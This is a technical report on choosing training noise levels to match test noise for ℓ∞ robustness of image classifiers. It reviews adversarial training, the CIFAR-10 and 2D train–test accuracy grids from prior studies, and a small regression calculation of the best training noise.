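# Matching training noise to test noise for ℓ∞ robustness

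## What do training noise, test noise and ℓ∞ robustness mean?

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on clean photographs, but small changes to the numbers can change the label. Some of these changes are random, such as noise from a camera sensor, and others are computed by someone trying to cause a mistake. A common remedy is to perturb the training pictures too, so that the network learns to give a picture and its slightly altered copies the same label. Whoever trains the network must choose how large to make these perturbations. The best size is not always the size expected at test time, even though that is the obvious choice.

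Size needs a definition first. Write an input as x and the change to it as δ. The ℓ∞ norm of the change, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is the set of all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and a perturbation of level ε is any member of that set. (Geometrically the "ball" is a cube with sides of length 2ε.)

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 coordinates. If one red value is 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1, then at ε = 8/255, about 0.031, it can change to anything between 112 and 128. Each of the other 3,071 coordinates can also change by up to 8, however much the rest change. A value of 3 could therefore drop to −5, which is outside the valid range. *Adversarial Examples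 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual fix for adversarial inputs, which is to clip such values back into that range.

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lists 8/255 as the common ℓ∞ level on CIFAR and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Researchers have linked this level to the point where people stop noticing the change, though an exact threshold is hard to justify. Noise experiments also use smaller levels, such as 0.01, which is about 2.5/255.

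In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give an older argument for limiting the largest change. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when every coordinate differs by less than that. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

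Noise levels in different papers are not always in the same units. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) train on CIFAR-10 with a level of 0.157, which corresponds to roughly 8/255 on the original pixel scale because they first divide each colour channel by its standard deviation (the two figures imply a divisor near 0.2). Without that division, 0.157 would be about 40/255.

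### Three demands on a classifier

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier f as robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in the ball. By that definition, a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every x. Measures of accuracy avoid this problem by comparing the prediction on the perturbed input with the true label.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network gets right. Three other measures, from least to most strict, cover perturbed inputs. Random-noise accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network gets right after a random perturbation is added to each. Adversarial accuracy is the share that stay correct under the worst perturbation an attack can find, where an attack is a search algorithm that tries to make the network fail. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a mathematical proof that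 the network answers correctly under every perturbation in the ball.

An input is safe if no perturbation in the ball produces a wrong answer. At a given ε, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of safe inputs, because every certified input is safe but some safe inputs may lack a proof. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound, because safe inputs survive every attack and unsafe ones may survive a weak attack. The exact share is hard to compute because, as de Jorge and colleagues note, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

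Adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench*, a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations. Under uniform noise of level 0.03, the network kept 97.6% of its correct answers on average, while a twenty-step attack left it with none. The 97.6% is an average over only the inputs that the network classified correctly without noise. Since clean accuracy was 94.85%, accuracy under noise was about 92.6% of the whole test set, not counting any errors that the noise happened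 to correct.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a spectrum from average-case to worst-case robustness, with "probabilistic robustness" in between, which tolerates errors on a small proportion of the perturbations around an input. Zhang and colleagues include a measure of this sort, in which an initially correct input passes only if the network's answer stays correct under at least 99% of the noise. For the same ordinary network, 89.8% of the initially correct inputs pass.

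Formulas make the differences sharper. Let (X, Y) be a random input with its true label, let E denote an average, and let φ be a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The natural risk is the average loss on clean inputs:

R_nat(f) = E[ φ(f(X), Y) ]

The adversarial risk replaces each input's loss with the largest loss anywhere in the ball:

R_adv(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of φ(f(X + δ), Y) ]

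Wang and colleagues proposed a third quantity, the statistically robust risk. It averages the loss over a noise distribution p(·|X) around each input, and then over the inputs:

R_stat(f) = E over (X, Y) of { E over X′ ~ p(·|X) of φ(f(X′), Y) }

If the noise distribution shrinks to the single point X, R_stat becomes the natural risk. With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, R_stat equals one minus the random-noise accuracy. If the network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies 1% of the surrounding ball, that image adds 0 to the natural error count, 0.01 to the statistical count under uniform noise, and 1 to the adversarial count.

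An average cannot exceed a maximum, so R_stat never exceeds R_adv as long as the noise stays inside the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore interpreted training on worst-case inputs as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise. Wang and colleagues object that minimising this bound can be the wrong goal. They imagine a network for reading medical scans that might resist every attack on 80% of patients but often fail under ordinary scanner noise on the other 20%. If no attacker exists, they would prefer a network that is right on 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it fully resists attacks on far fewer patients.

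### Noise augmentation, step by step

Training on noisy inputs changes very little in an ordinary training loop.

1. Take a small batch of training inputs. For every coordinate of every input, draw a number uniformly from [−ε, ε], independently of the rest.
2. Add these numbers to the inputs and keep the labels as they are.
3. Run the noisy inputs through the network and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then go on to the next batch.
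5. After the last batch, begin another pass through the data with entirely new draws.

The red value of 120 might become 123.2 in one pass and 113.1 in the next. In a single draw across 3,072 coordinates, the largest change is almost always close to ε, but the average change is ε/2.

The inner average in R_stat runs over infinitely many perturbations, so a computer has to estimate it. With N inputs and C noise draws for each, the estimate is

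(1/N) Σₙ (1/C) Σₘ φ(f(x′ₙₘ), yₙ)

where x′ₙₘ is the m-th noisy copy of input n. Wang and colleagues set C = 1. A single draw says almost nothing reliable about a single input, but it is an unbiased estimate, too high for some inputs and too low for others, and over a large dataset the errors mostly cancel. Many inputs contribute hardly any error in the first place. On CIFAR-10 more than 80% of the 10,000 test images were right under essentially all the noise that Wang and colleagues sampled. Even if each of the others were a coin flip, one draw per image would give an accuracy with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points from the noise.

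Training has a further advantage because each input gets new noise in every pass, so after 30 passes the network has trained on 30 noisy versions of it. Wang and colleagues found that five draws per pass gave similar performance to one, and training with one draw takes no more computation than training without noise. Zhang and colleagues reported that a pass over CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds with or without noise, but 61 seconds with a method that concentrates on the largest losses and therefore needs many draws per input.

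With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the errors no longer cancel well, so the estimate needs more than one draw per input. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used one draw per image for CIFAR-10 but ten per point for a small two-dimensional dataset. Their classifier for the small dataset was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), which had no repeated passes to supply fresh noise. Extra draws may also help a little in large networks. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, reached 74.3% test accuracy with 16 draws per image and 74.1% with one on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Their augmentations were random flips and crops, so the result applies to pixel noise only by analogy.

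### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the same loop and replaces the random draw in step 1 with an attack on the network as it currently stands. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues the aim is to find weights θ that minimise the adversarial risk:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss. For each batch, the inner maximisation finds a damaging δ for every input. The outer minimisation then updates the weights on x + δ as if it were ordinary data. The worst δ changes whenever the weights do, so this update might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the support in practice comes from experiments, in which the loss on the attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

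The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the cheapest way to do the inner step. Near x the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to coordinate i. Under an ℓ∞ limit each coordinate can be set separately, and the best setting is the full ε in the direction of gᵢ:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

So the red value of 120 becomes either 112 or 128. This is the exact worst case for logistic regression, but only a guess for a deep network, based on the slope at one point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed. When a network is trained with this guess, it may suddenly lose all resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

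Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the slope again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate outside the ball back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, all on the 0–255 scale, from a random starting point inside the ball. If the red value starts at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stops at 128, the edge of the ball. They saw no benefit in using several random starts per batch, since the next pass over the data uses a new start anyway. Similar reasoning applies to the single noise draw.

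PGD is slow because each step requires running the network forward and backward again. Zhang and colleagues measured 30 seconds per pass for PGD training and 3 for noise augmentation, and Wang and colleagues put the slowdown at about six times.

Some methods combine noise with an attack and can perturb an input by more than their stated radius. De Jorge and colleagues propose a method that adds uniform noise of up to 2ε by default, then takes an FGSM step of ε from the noisy point without projecting the result back into the ε-ball. A coordinate can therefore move by as much as 3ε, even though the nominal radius is ε.

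### The train–test grid

To compare training levels one trains a separate model at each level and evaluates every model at every test level. The accuracies form a grid. In the layout that Siedel and colleagues use, the training level ε_train runs along the columns and the test level ε_test down the rows. A small version looks like this:

| | ε_train = 0 | ε_train = 0.03 | ε_train = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
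| ε_test = 0 | matched | training above test | training above test |
| ε_test = 0.03 | training below test | matched | training above test |
| ε_test = 0.10 | training below test | training below test | matched |

The top row shows clean accuracies, and the left column shows results for the model trained without noise. The diagonal shows matched training, where ε_train = ε_test. Each row compares models at the same level of test noise, so it can be used to choose a training level when the test noise is known. Each column shows how one model's accuracy changes as the test noise grows. The same layout works for attacks if each row is labelled with its attack, and for certified accuracy, where ε_test is the radius that the proof covers.

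Adding a training noise level to the grid takes far more computation than adding a level of random test noise, because it requires training new networks. Siedel and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of eight noise levels from 0 to 0.15, 160 in total. The repeats matter because neighbouring cells can differ by less than the variation between runs.

Siedel and colleagues expected the model trained with matching noise to perform best when the test noise is large. Wang and colleagues had given a looser guideline that training noise should cover any perturbation of concern. They reported generally good results from training with noise of higher variance than the test noise.

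## Which training level gives the best accuracy under random test noise?

The best training level is usually close to the test level, but often not equal to it. The most detailed evidence comes from two grids of training and test noise levels that Siedel and colleagues produced in 2022, one for a small two-dimensional dataset and one for CIFAR-10. In both, when the test noise was weak, the best model had usually trained on stronger noise. When the test noise was strong, the best model had trained at the test level or somewhat below it. On CIFAR-10, the best training level beat matched training by less than one percentage point, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Training far from the test level lowered accuracy by much more.

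### Two-dimensional data

The first dataset has 4,674 points in two classes. Each point has two coordinates between 0 and 1. Siedel and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees at each of nine levels of uniform noise from 0 to 0.03, and tested each forest at all nine levels. They repeated this 1,200 times to average out random variation from data splits, training and noise draws. The level 0.004 is half the class separation distance. Up to that level, the noise boxes around points of different classes cannot overlap, so in principle a classifier can classify every noisy point correctly.

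The table gives most of the grid, in per cent. Columns are training levels and rows are test levels. Bold marks the best model in each row, and italics mark the matched model.

| ε_test | 0 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *99.53* | 99.75 | **99.78** | 99.77 | 99.50 | 98.99 | 97.35 |
| 0.004 | 99.41 | *99.67* | **99.73** | 99.72 | 99.49 | 99.01 | 97.44 |
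| 0.007 | 99.17 | 99.46 | ***99.54*** | 99.54 | 99.32 | 98.87 | 97.38 |
| 0.01 | 98.78 | 99.08 | 99.18 | ***99.19*** | 99.01 | 98.62 | 97.24 |
| 0.015 | 97.87 | 98.13 | 98.22 | **98.27** | *98.20* | 97.92 | 96.81 |
| 0.02 | 96.77 | 96.97 | 97.04 | 97.09 | **97.11** | *96.96* | 96.20 |
| 0.03 | 94.40 | 94.50 | 94.55 | 94.59 | 94.67 | **94.70** | *94.45* |

Training at 0.007 gives the best accuracy on clean data and at every test level up to 0.007. Above that, the best training level rises more slowly than the test level. It is 0.01 for test levels of 0.01 and 0.015, 0.015 for 0.02, and 0.02 for 0.03.

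These differences in accuracy are small because the forest is nearly perfect even without noise, but they are larger as a share of its errors. On clean data, the forest trained without noise gets 0.47% of points wrong and the one trained at 0.007 gets 0.22% wrong, so training with noise removes more than half of the errors. The 0.007 forest is also more accurate than the one trained without noise at all nine test levels.

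With 1,200 runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the best models are narrow, from about ±0.01 points on clean data to ±0.06 points at test level 0.03. Wherever the best model is not the matched one, the gap between the two is at most 0.25 points, but their intervals do not overlap, so matched training is slightly worse at those levels on this dataset. It is sometimes less clear which of the other training levels is best. At test level 0.02, for example, training at 0.015 gives 97.105% and training at 0.01 gives 97.092%, each with an interval of about ±0.04 points.

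Noise training doesn't improve every kind of classifier. Siedel and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Its clean accuracy stayed constant for training levels up to 0.007 and was higher than the forest's throughout that range. Noise training helped the forest because its boundaries were too close to some points, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundaries were already far enough away. Results were broadly similar on two other 2D datasets and when noise was measured by ordinary straight-line distance.

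### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 they trained 20 wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier, at each level. Each network was trained for 30 passes through the data with the usual random flips and crops. The next table has the same layout as before, and question marks show five figures that are probably wrong. The level 0.106 is again half the class separation distance, which is far larger here than on the 2D data.

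| ε_test | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *91.7* | **91.9** | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 91.5 | *91.9* | **92.0** | 91.4 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| 0.02 | 90.7 | 91.5 | ***91.9*** | 91.5 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.2 | 82.1 |
| 0.03 | 89.2 | 91.6? | **91.6** | *91.5* | 90.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.05 | 84.1 | 89.3? | 89.3 | 90.5 | ***90.8*** | 89.5 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
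| 0.07 | 76.7 | 84.1? | 84.1 | 87.3 | **90.1** | *89.9* | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| 0.106 | 59.3 | 67.5? | 67.5 | 74.1 | 83.8 | **88.3** | *88.2* | 84.2 |
| 0.15 | 37.5 | 42.8? | 42.8 | 49.7 | 65.3 | 77.3 | **86.1** | *85.4* |

From test level 0.03 upward, the published averages for training levels 0.01 and 0.02 are identical to three decimal places. Two separate sets of 20 networks are very unlikely to match at five test levels in a row. The confidence intervals differ, for example ±1.8 and ±1.7 points at test level 0.106, which suggests that someone accidentally copied the averages from one column to the other.

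A robustness score printed under the grid shows which column is wrong. Siedel and colleagues define it as the relative change in accuracy between clean data and test level 0.106:

score = (accuracy at ε_test = 0.106 − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

For the networks trained at 0.01, the printed score is −33.977% and the clean accuracy is 91.932%. These imply an accuracy at 0.106 of 91.932 × (1 − 0.33977), or about 60.7%, but the printed value is 67.5%. The other seven scores, including the one for 0.02, match their columns to the last digit. The error is therefore probably in the lower part of the 0.01 column, and the 0.02 column is probably right.

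Only one of the five figures can be recovered this way, because the score uses only one noisy test level. The other four probably lie between their neighbours in the columns for 0 and 0.02, as 60.7% does. The error makes training at 0.01 look better under strong noise than it was, but it is unlikely to change which model is best in any row. The only close case is test level 0.03, where the copied figure of 91.6% equals the best one. The networks trained at 0.01 scored 91.5% at test level 0.02, and their accuracy should not rise when the noise gets stronger.

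With that correction, the pattern resembles the one on the 2D data. The best training level is always within one step of the test level. It is 0.01 for clean images and 0.02 for test level 0.01. At test levels 0.02 and 0.05, training at the same level gives the best accuracy. At 0.03, 0.07, 0.106 and 0.15, training one step lower is best, so the best training level for the strongest test noise is 0.106.

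Part of this pattern comes from the limits of the grid. The best training level cannot be below zero on clean data, and it cannot be above 0.15 at test level 0.15, because that was the highest level used in training. The rows in between do not have this problem. The steps are also coarse, so a best level of 0.07 for test level 0.106 means only that the true optimum is probably between 0.05 and 0.106.

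### How much of the CIFAR-10 pattern is chance?

The matched CIFAR-10 model trails the most accurate model by only 0.25 points on clean data, less than 0.2 points at every test level from 0.01 to 0.106, and 0.78 points at 0.15. With 20 networks per level, the confidence intervals on these averages are mostly between ±0.3 and ±0.5 points, which is too wide to settle most of the comparisons.

Clean accuracy is the most interesting case, because a gain there would mean that a little noise improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Average clean accuracy is 91.68 ± 0.30% without training noise and 91.93 ± 0.32% with training noise at 0.01. Siedel and colleagues report that no level of training noise improves clean accuracy significantly at the 95% level, and they treat the result as only suggestive. Their intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between networks trained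 in the same way. If the true gain is a quarter of a point, an experiment would need roughly 110 networks per level for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Only the gap at test level 0.15 looks larger than chance. Training at 0.106 gives 86.13 ± 0.43% and matched training gives 85.35 ± 0.51%. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the two sets of runs are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the grid offers eight such comparisons and the best training level in each row is picked after seeing the results. The 2D results are stronger evidence for the general claim that matching is not always best. On CIFAR-10, it is safer to conclude that a moderate mismatch between training and test noise makes little difference.

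At test level 0.106, networks trained at 0.07 are just as accurate as those trained at 0.106. Matching still seems natural because every network in the grid trained at 0.03 or above is most accurate when the test level equals its training level. Networks trained at 0.106, for example, get 86.1% on clean images, 88.2% at test level 0.106 and 86.1% at 0.15.

### What does a mismatch cost?

Training at a noise level far from the best one greatly reduces accuracy, and these differences are statistically clear. At test level 0.15, networks trained at 0.05 reach 65.3% and networks trained without noise reach 37.5%, compared with 86.1% for the best training level. Too much training noise also reduces accuracy. Training at 0.15 lowers clean accuracy from 91.7% to 82.0%.

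Too much training noise may not always be safer than too little. For pairs of noise levels, the next table gives the number of points lost, compared with the best network in the row, by training at the lower level and testing at the higher one, and by doing the reverse.

| Pair of levels | Ratio | Trained low, tested high | Trained high, tested low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 and 0.106 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
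| 0.106 and 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 and 0.07 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 and 0.106 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.07 and 0.15 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 3.0 | 20.8 | 8.3 |

In these rows, training with too little noise by a factor of about 1.5 doesn't reduce accuracy, while training with too much by the same factor reduces it by a few points. Near a factor of two, both errors reduce accuracy by about the same amount, and by a factor of three, too little noise is much worse. Training slightly below the test noise is therefore reasonable when its level is known fairly well, but it is better to train above the estimate when it could be off by a large factor.

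This rule does not carry over to the 2D data, where training with too much noise hurts the random forest much more than training with too little. The forest trained at 0.03 loses 2.4 points on clean data, while the forest trained without noise loses only 0.3 points at test level 0.03. Training without noise does little harm here because the forest is not very sensitive to test noise. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise lost more than half its accuracy under strong test noise.

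Training with too little noise also makes accuracy vary more from one network to the next. At test level 0.15, the average accuracy of networks trained without noise has an interval of ±2.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of more than 4 points between individual networks. The standard deviation is about 1 point for networks trained at the same noise level as the test. A single network trained without noise could easily score 33% or 42% on the same test, so an experiment that trains only one can be very misleading.

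### Wang and colleagues' experiments

An earlier, smaller CIFAR-10 grid by Wang and colleagues seems at first to contradict this result. They trained networks at three noise levels, tested them at the same three, and found that the network trained at the test level did best each time. Siedel and colleagues reused their network design and number of training passes, so the two experiments are easy to compare. Wang and colleagues' levels of 0.157 and 0.5 are roughly 0.03 and 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table compares their test accuracies, averaged over five runs, with the closest cells of the larger grid.

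| Test level | Wang: trained at 0 | Wang: at 0.03 | Wang: at 0.10 | Siedel: at 0 | Siedel: at 0.03 | Siedel: at 0.106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **92.9** | 92.2 | 87.9 | **91.7** | 91.3 | 86.1 |
| 0.03 | 89.4 | **92.4** | 88.1 | 89.2 | **91.5** | 86.3 |
| about 0.10 | 57.6 | 76.0 | **89.9** | 59.3 | 74.1 | **88.2** |

The two sets of results agree closely. Among these three training levels, the matched one gives the highest accuracy in every row of both experiments. The networks that beat the matched ones in the larger grid were trained at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07, and Wang and colleagues had no networks at those levels. A three-level grid can show how much accuracy is lost with a large mismatch, but it cannot identify the best training level.

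They concluded that too much training noise hurts accuracy less than too little. Their strongest training noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points, while training without noise lowered accuracy under the strongest test noise by 32.3 points. This agrees with the larger grid, since both cases are very large mismatches between training and test noise.

Wang and colleagues' strongest noise lowered clean accuracy from 98.7% to 93.7% on the training images and from 92.9% to 87.9% on the test images. Since both fell by 5.0 points, the network lost test accuracy because it had learned the training images less well, not because it generalised worse to new ones.

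In the same experiment, an adversarially trained network, which had trained on worst-case perturbations of about 0.03, still reached 86.1% accuracy under random noise of about 0.10. The network trained on random noise of 0.03 reached only 76.0%. When the random test noise was also 0.03, however, the adversarially trained network was less accurate, at 88.1% against 92.4%. Wang and colleagues looked at individual images to find out why. The adversarially trained network was almost always either right under nearly all the noise around an image or wrong under nearly all of it. The noise-trained network was right under only some of the noise for many images, and these partial successes gave it the higher average accuracy.

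#### Handwritten digits

A second experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues trained one network with a single hidden layer at each of the levels 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They tested each network at many levels from 0.001, which is too small to see, to 0.7, where people also struggle to read the digits.

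Training with noise reduced errors relative to training on clean digits at nearly every test level equal to or above the training level, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The exception was the network trained at 0.1, which did slightly worse than the clean-trained one once the test noise passed 0.4, four times its training level. At very low test levels, the noise-trained networks were less accurate than the clean-trained one. This is little evidence about whether weak noise can improve clean accuracy on MNIST, because 0.1 was the smallest nonzero training level.

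In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues weighted mistakes on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as other mistakes, as one might for pedestrians in front of a self-driving car. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is unbounded and so has no exact ℓ∞ level. Networks trained on clean digits overfitted quickly, and their weighted loss on noisy digits was several orders of magnitude higher than that of noise-trained networks. The noise-trained network even had a far lower loss on noisy digits than the clean-trained network had on clean ones. The benefit of noise can therefore depend on how heavily confident mistakes are penalised, which accuracy does not measure. Training also lasted 1,000 passes through the data, which made overfitting more likely for the clean-trained network.

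Wang and colleagues report that robustness to one noise distribution carried over well to others, so it seems a user need not know the exact test distribution in advance. However, the CIFAR-10 results clearly show that the size of the noise still matters.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No published replication of the Siedel grids appears to exist as of October 2026. Recent studies address related questions, but none compares a full range of training levels with a full range of test levels under uniform noise.

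Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) come closest to this question in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They also varied the share of training images that received noise, from 0% to 100%, and ran each setting ten times. Adding noise to only 5% of the images greatly improved accuracy on noisy test images, and the benefit levelled off at around 10%. Accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable with the weakest noise but fell with the two stronger settings, especially when many training images were noisy.

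The study by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues adds a variable that the grids leave out, the share of noisy images, which matters as well as the noise level. But they tested each network only on clean images and on noise of its own training strength, so their results cannot show whether matching the two strengths gives the best accuracy. They observe that networks trained at 0.5 do worse on noisy images than those trained at 0.1, and suggest that such strong noise may regularise the network too much. However, the networks trained at 0.5 were also tested on much stronger noise, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the test images. If their pixels run from 0 to 1, even their weakest noise has a larger standard deviation than uniform noise at 0.15, the highest level in the Siedel grid.

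*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) reports how training with multiplicative noise affected accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise replaces each input value x with x(1 + κZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian draw and κ sets the strength, so large values receive more noise than small ones and zeros receive none. For a simple network with one hidden layer, noise of about κ = 0.2 raised accuracy, but stronger noise steadily lowered it, to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. A convolutional network, the type usually used for images, did not improve. It kept its original accuracy under weak noise and lost accuracy under stronger noise.

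That difference fits the earlier results reasonably well. The random forest clearly gained accuracy from weak noise, the nearest-neighbour classifier gained none, and any gain for the wide residual network was too small to confirm. Whether weak noise improves clean accuracy may depend more on the classifier than on the noise.

Zhang and colleagues have the largest collection of models that could help answer this question. Their benchmark contains 229 trained models on seven datasets, including networks trained with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise (Laplace noise produces large changes more often than Gaussian noise does). But they set out to compare training methods rather than noise levels for a given method. A direct replication would need many more than 20 networks per level and several training levels just below each test level, where the CIFAR-10 grid has only one or two.

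## Why can the best training level differ from the test level?

With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss, no training level beats the test level. Real training meets none of these conditions, and each failure can shift the best level. With limited data and random noise, the best training level is often higher than the test level, because noise also stops a model from relying too heavily on chance patterns in its training data. In Siedel and colleagues' measurements, the best level was sometimes lower than the test level under strong noise, and the reason for this is less clear. For worst-case perturbations, the best level also depends on the number of samples and on which features the attack can reach.

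### The case for matching

Let R_ε(f) be either the statistically robust risk or the adversarial risk of a classifier f at level ε, and let f_ε be the classifier with the smallest R_ε. Then for any other training level ε′,

R_ε(f_ε) ≤ R_ε(f_ε′)

The inequality holds by definition, because the left side is the lowest loss any classifier can reach at level ε. If ε is the test level, the left side is the loss from matched training. The inequality allows ties, so other training levels may do equally well. The workshop paper *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* describes matching as standard practice when the type of robustness is known in advance.

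The training objective is the average loss over n training inputs, which differs from the expected loss. The classifier with the lowest average loss may have fitted chance patterns in the sample that won't appear in new data. Training may also miss the minimum, for example because it stops early or, in adversarial training, because a weak attack doesn't find the worst perturbations.

The model needs to be flexible because the inequality compares losses, while the grids list accuracies. The inequality itself also holds within any limited family of classifiers. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the right class. Under random noise, a fully flexible model with the lowest possible cross-entropy outputs the true probability of each class given the noisy input, so choosing the most probable class gives the highest possible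 accuracy. With a less flexible model, reducing the average loss may lead to more wrong answers, so the training level with the lowest loss can differ from the one with the highest accuracy.

### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

Training noise also makes the learned function smoother. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the penalty that noise adds to the loss. Take a network with one output f(x), squared error as the loss, and independent noise δ with mean zero and variance t in every coordinate. For small noise, expanding f around x and averaging over δ gives

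E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + t Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + t (f(x) − y) Σ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is large when a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. The third has no lower bound, so minimising this approximation directly can fail. Bishop showed that, for training, the penalty reduces to the second term, which contains the first derivatives. Roughly, this is because the best f(x) is close to the average of y at x, so the errors f(x) − y cancel out in the third term.

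For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the derivatives are the weights and the formula is exact. The penalty is t|w|², the noise variance t times the sum of the squared weights. This is ridge regression, a standard way to keep weights small. Uniform noise of level ε has variance ε²/3, so doubling the training level quadruples the penalty.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the same smoothing as a change in the target the network learns. With noise, the effective target at each point becomes a weighted average of the original targets around it. For instance, a sharp step from class 0 to class 1 becomes a ramp of width 2ε under uniform noise if the inputs are evenly spread. They also note that training needs many more presentations of the data to average out the noise.

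Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied averaging over noise draws in a random feature model, a network whose first layer is random and fixed. They found that Gaussian training noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise injections tends to infinity. With few injections, the particular draws also affect the result.

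The training level therefore both prepares the model for noise at test time and limits how closely the model fits its training sample. A level that works well for one purpose may not work well for the other.

### How much extra noise does limited data call for?

A small regression problem shows the size of this effect. The calculation is original to this report. It still assumes exact optimisation and a model of the right form, and drops only the assumption of unlimited data.

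Suppose y = w*·x plus label noise of variance σ². The d features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, both in the n training points and in the population. Let B = |w*|² be the signal strength. Ordinary least squares returns w* plus a random error whose variance, summed over all the weights, is V = dσ²/n.

1. Train with input noise of variance t, averaged over infinitely many draws. The penalty t|w|² multiplies every least-squares weight by c = 1/(1 + t).
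2. Test with input noise of variance s = ε_test²/3. Apart from σ², which no model can remove, the expected squared error is

(1 − c)²B + c²V + s c²(B + V)

3. Choose c to minimise this sum. The answer is c = B / [(1 + s)(B + V)], which gives

t = s + (1 + s)V/B

In step 2, the first term is the error from shrinking the true weights, the second comes from the limited sample, and the third comes from the test noise. In terms of levels, the result is

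ε_train² = ε_test² + (3 + ε_test²)V/B

The next table gives the best training levels. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so these levels are not on the pixel scale.

| Test level | Best training level, V/B = 0.1 | Best training level, V/B = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
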